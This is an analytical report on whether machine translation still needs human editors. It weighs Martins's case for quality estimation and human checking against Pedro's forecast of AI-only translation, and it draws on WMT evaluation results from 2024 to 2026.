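Liu and colleagues had people edit every translation, without using a quality estimate to choose which ones to edit. Their figures still support the idea behind routing. For English–German, editing removed 2.62 error points per passage from the middle-ranked system's translations and only 0.32 from the top-ranked system's. An hour of editing is therefore likely to do more good on poor translations, provided the estimator can find them.

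They also show a limit to how much editors can improve strong machine output. In the top-ranked system's German, editing raised the share of passages without errors from 33.5% to 45.7%, but it reduced the number of major errors by only 4.3%, and some passages got worse. A company that used people mainly to prevent serious mistakes would have gained much less than the rise in error-free passages suggests.

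The paper assumes, based on earlier research and Google's internal statistics, that editing the best machine translations costs 60% as much as human translation. The experiment did not measure this figure. The Czech timings suggest a much smaller saving, although they come from older systems and a different language.

Liu and colleagues' results also support Unbabel's second check, in which software reviews its editors' corrections. Human editors changed only 35% of the German passages that another person had translated, compared with 68% of those from the top-ranked machine, even though the human translations had more error points. The researchers suggest that people overlook errors in human work because its patterns are familiar. A language model improved the human translations much more than a human editor did in German, and slightly more in English.

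## Martins's reasons for keeping people in the loop, and the case for removing them

Martins made his case for human checking in Unbabel's *The missing kiwi of machine translation* (2019), an article on the company's website that announced OpenKiwi. He began with a forecast from 1954. IBM researchers had just given the first public demonstration of their machine translation system, and they expected human translators to be obsolete within a few years. Martins then explained why people were still needed. Laid out as premises, his argument is:

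1. Translation takes knowledge of a conversation's context, its cultural background and its hidden meanings.
2. People have this knowledge, and machines do not yet have it.
3. People are therefore not confident enough in machine translation to let it go out unchecked.
4. Quality estimation shows which translations need a check and highlights the likely mistakes.
5. The editors' corrections become training data, so the machine makes fewer mistakes over time.

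In April 2026 the website carried the article with Martins's byline and biography, but in July 2026 it credited Chloé Andrews, a marketing manager at Unbabel whose name is also on a 2024 press release. Martins is almost certainly the author. The writer explains in the first person why quality estimation is "the missing link in translation", and Kepler and colleagues, including Martins, open the OpenKiwi paper with the same phrase. The article also lists the same three uses for quality estimation as Martins's 2017 paper.

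Martins's conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which he limited to the technology of the day. He wrote that machines "don't yet have that kind of knowledge" and that their translation remained highly mechanical, "at least for now". Better machines could therefore overturn his conclusion without showing that he was wrong in 2019. The last premise also suggests that his conclusion may not last, because a machine that keeps learning from corrections should need fewer of them.

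It also doesn't follow that a system without this knowledge needs a person to check its translations. A system with no grasp of culture might still translate password-reset instructions correctly every time. How much the missing knowledge matters to a customer depends on how often it causes mistakes and how much harm they do.

Another difficulty is that the estimator is also software. If software can't detect a hidden meaning when it translates, the estimator may not detect that a translation has lost that meaning. Martins could reply that spotting a bad translation is easier than producing a good one, and that an estimator trained on human corrections learns some of what the editors know. The strength of that reply depends on the estimator's record, including the errors it misses.

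### Pedro's forecast and the Tower model

To support his second premise, Martins quoted Vasco Pedro, Unbabel's chief executive, who had compared training a translation system to "teaching a parrot to talk". Five years later, Pedro took the opposite view and launched Widn.AI, a translation service without human editors, at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 13 November 2024. He explained his reasons to CNBC in an interview that Newsio reposted as *Startup CEO says humans won't be needed for translation in 3 years*.

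Pedro said that Unbabel had combined AI with people because AI was not good enough when the company started. He now believed that translation was "fully in the realm of AI capabilities". He said people kept a "razor thin" advantage in very hard cases, and he found it hard to see why anyone would need humans to translate anything in three years' time. So he and Martins agreed that the need for people depended on the state of the technology.

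He still expected some people to be responsible for making sure that things got translated and reached the right places. Those people might not be able to read the translations, and would then have to rely on the software's own estimate of their quality.

Pedro had a commercial interest in the forecast because he was trying to raise between $20 million and $50 million for Widn.AI. He expected revenue per translated word to fall drastically and a growing volume of text to make up for it. At a press conference, he described the product as potentially a first step towards "much more of an AI-only company", according to The Portugal News. In its launch announcement, Unbabel (2024) offered Widn.AI to individuals and businesses of all sizes, but said that the product was not actively aimed at large enterprises with their own translation teams.

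Widn.AI ran on Tower, a large language model that Unbabel had adapted for translation. Kahn (2024), in *Unbabel says its new AI model has dethroned OpenAI's GPT-4*, reports that Unbabel trained the model first on a large public collection of text in many languages, and then on a smaller set of high-quality translations. Unbabel had earlier used quality estimation to decide which translations an editor should see. For Tower, it used its estimation model, CometKiwi, to help choose the translations for the second stage of training.

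Martins helped build Tower. Duarte Alves and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper that lists Martins last of 13 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The AI-only product that Pedro launched therefore drew on Martins's own research.

In Unbabel's tests from June 2024, Tower narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on most of six language pairs. Its largest lead was about 1.5%, for English–Korean, and it was slightly behind for English–German. By November, Unbabel was reporting first place in 8 of 11 language pairs at WMT. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which presents the WMT results, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

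### What WMT's results show about the forecast

Pedro's three years end in November 2027. WMT provides a partial test because its annotators often score human translations alongside machine translations without assuming the human version is correct.

On this measure, machines caught up quickly. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the rankings from three years of WMT's MQM evaluations. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year, the two human translations for English–German came sixth and ninth of 19, the English–Spanish one came eighth of 15, and the Japanese–Chinese one came second of 15. Annotators also marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair and year, so "human quality" is not a fixed standard.

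The ranking also depends on how people score the translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) applied several scoring methods to a sample of the 2024 translations. Machine systems scored higher than the human version on accuracy, but different methods ranked the systems differently.

WMT's 2026 test was harder. It included transcripts of videos and social media posts with screenshots, and annotators judged the translations against the video or image as well as the text. They marked each error as minor or major and gave a score from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed these judgements for 16 language pairs and 44 systems, counting the human translators as systems. Human translation from scratch had the highest average. Human post-editing came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did.

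These positions are only a rough guide, because annotators scored different systems on different texts, and human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs. For the other ten, including English into Kazakh, Armenian and Korean, the results cannot show whether a person would have done better.

Kanojia and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between the human translations and their own machine entry on identical segments:

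| Text | Human version | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | From scratch | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| Everything else | From scratch | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Speech | Post-edited | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Everything else | Post-edited | 79.7 | 77.5 |

The human translators did about as well on speech as on other text, while the machine entry did much worse on speech. On software text, the machine entry was indistinguishable from human translation from scratch, and on news, from human post-editing.

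This entry came only 13th of 44, so it understates what the best machines could do. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, averaged between 82 and 83 on the segments it shared with that entry, about a point below human translation from scratch. The two averages cover different texts and languages, so they don't show which was better, but "razor thin" is a fair description of the gap in average quality in 2026. On spoken items, Gemini's average was about 79, which suggests a wider gap there. It scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

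That difference is directly relevant to Martins's second premise, since a video or screenshot supplies context that the words alone may lack. But some systems worked from automatic transcripts, which contain their own mistakes, and had no access to the video, so the difference does not prove that the models failed to understand the context. A human translator given only the same transcript might also have struggled.

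Results by language come from Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere. They had people mark the errors of one strong system, though not one of the very best, on WMT's 2024 and 2026 tests. The table gives the share of segments with at least one major error, ordered from the highest share in 2026 to the lowest:

| Language | 2024 test | 2026 test |
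|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Overall | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The same system was tested both times, so the rise reflects harder texts and perhaps stricter annotators, some of whom were different. Kocmi and colleagues consider the 2024 test nearly solved for widely used languages. Everyday business text may be closer to that older test than to the 2026 one, which would favour Pedro. Even so, a company that sent out this system's translations unchecked would have delivered a major error in about one segment in six on the easier test.

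Human work also contains major errors. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis, annotators marked an average of 0.30 major errors per segment in translations from scratch, 0.36 in post-edited translations and 0.55 in the machine entry. A human check would therefore reduce major errors but not eliminate them.

Cohere's developers also found a weakness close to the one Martins had described. People who evaluated early versions of their 2026 model reported trouble with tone, formality and idioms. The developers built special training data for each, expecting more training to reduce these problems.

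Rankings also depend on whether people or programs judge the translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a program that ranked the 2026 systems without human scores. The program put human post-editing first, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch mid-table, at 13.3. Human annotators had put translation from scratch at the top. A company that relied on this program alone would have concluded that many machines translate better than people working from scratch.

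On this evidence, Pedro's forecast is plausible for software text and news in the languages tested, but less so for speech and social media. These comparisons used GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining gap may already be smaller.

### Moving the check inside the model

Martins's own research has moved part of the checking from editors to software. A translation system normally searches for the translation to which it assigns the highest probability, which is not always the best one. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Patrick Fernandes, Martins and colleagues used quality measures to choose among many candidate translations. One method scores each candidate with an estimator and keeps the highest-scoring one. Another, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, compares each candidate with all the others, as if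 they were references, and keeps the one with the best average score.

In 2017, Unbabel had said the first method would nearly solve machine translation if the estimator were perfect. Kanojia and colleagues used two imperfect ones, CometKiwi and Google's MetricX, for their entry. Seven models produced about 80,000 candidate translations of 3,277 documents, and the researchers' first selection program chose the candidates that ranked best on the two estimators. About 145 of its choices were in the wrong language. For English–Kazakh, 54 of the 198 selected documents were not in Kazakh, and 51 of those were in Russian. The estimators had given high scores to fluent Russian, a mistake that anyone who reads Kazakh would have seen at once.

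Adding a program that identifies languages fixed this, but the final version, which relied mainly on MetricX, still sometimes picked weaker translations. Where it had picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the entry scored within about two points of the six strongest systems. Where it had picked one from a smaller, openly available model, the entry fell 14 to 17 points behind them. On data from 2025, the three estimators the team tested, including xCOMET, agreed with people about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Estimators can separate usable translations from broken ones but are much less useful for choosing between two that both look good.

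Other selection methods may do better. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model produce a series of candidates by repeatedly asking it to refine its work. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted, as in a round-robin tournament. On the 2025 test, this method clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

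QUARTZ, a project led by Unbabel, had the narrower aim of building translation systems that make fewer critical errors in conversations between users. *QUARTZ* (de Souza, Rei and colleagues, 2022), a short project description that Martins co-wrote, describes these conversations as content that does not tolerate such errors. Unbabel's chat service could send messages without human editing, so a safer model was the main protection available for those messages.

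Martins coordinates DECOLLAGE, short for "Deep Cognition Learning for Language Generation", a project that the European Research Council funds from 2023 to 2028. One of its goals is a language model that can predict the quality of its own output, which the project's website calls an "inner voice" or a critic. Another is to let the model use context, such as the rest of a document, the earlier turns of a conversation or facts about the surroundings. In the 2019 article, Martins gave the lack of such context as a reason for keeping people involved.

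He explained the thinking behind the project in a talk at Técnico on 17 May 2023. Its title, *I apologize for any confusion, I made a mistake in my previous response*, imitates a chatbot's apology. In the abstract, Martins acknowledged that users commonly found large language models able to reason, plan and explain their decisions, often convincingly. But he argued that the models were "very limited in fundamental ways", partly because each was a single undivided system, a design he thought suited perception but not higher-level thinking. He was judging the models of early 2023, and he presented their limits as problems for research to solve.

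Cohere's model has a simple built-in critic. It writes a draft, marks the errors and then corrects them. According to Kocmi and colleagues, this raised its average score on the 2026 test slightly, from 83.6 to 84.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A model that misreads an idiom while translating may misread it again while checking, whereas a separate estimator or a person has a better chance of catching the error.

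A model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong could also be used to decide which translations go to a human editor. Unbabel's router made that decision using a score from a separate program. DECOLLAGE's goals are compatible with either use.

### Readers who cannot check a translation

Unbabel's design assumed a company with bilingual editors on call, but most people who use machine translation have nobody to ask. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. Martins is one of the paper's 20 authors, who also include specialists in translation studies and in how people use computers. The paper grew out of discussions among them, so it is weaker evidence of his personal views than the 2019 article.

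Carpuat and colleagues point out that users who don't know the target language can't post-edit a machine translation but still have to decide whether to send or publish it. Translation may also be a hidden step inside another program, which makes its reliability even harder to judge. In the 2019 article, Martins had written that people lacked the confidence to leave machine translation unchecked, whereas Carpuat and colleagues warn that users may trust it too much. Awkward wording tends to reduce users' trust more than a wrong meaning does, although the wrong meaning can mislead them more.

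The authors therefore ask for tools that help users weigh the risks, such as displays that show the original beside the translation, or the output of two systems so that differences stand out. They also want developers to teach users what machine translation can and cannot do, and to work out when and how to tell readers that a machine translated a text. But extra information does not always help. In one experiment they cite, translating a text back into the user's own language made people more confident but did not improve the translations they produced.

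They also want researchers to test translations in the situations where people use them. They support giving evaluators a brief like the one a professional translator normally gets, which explains who will read the text and why. An error that hardly matters in a restaurant review could be dangerous in a hospital's discharge instructions.

Their main example is medical care, where interpreters are often unavailable and doctors already use general-purpose translation apps. In a study they cite, quality estimates generally helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation, but missed the most clinically serious errors. For such settings they describe tools built on phrases that experts have translated and checked before the conversation starts, when there is still time to do so.
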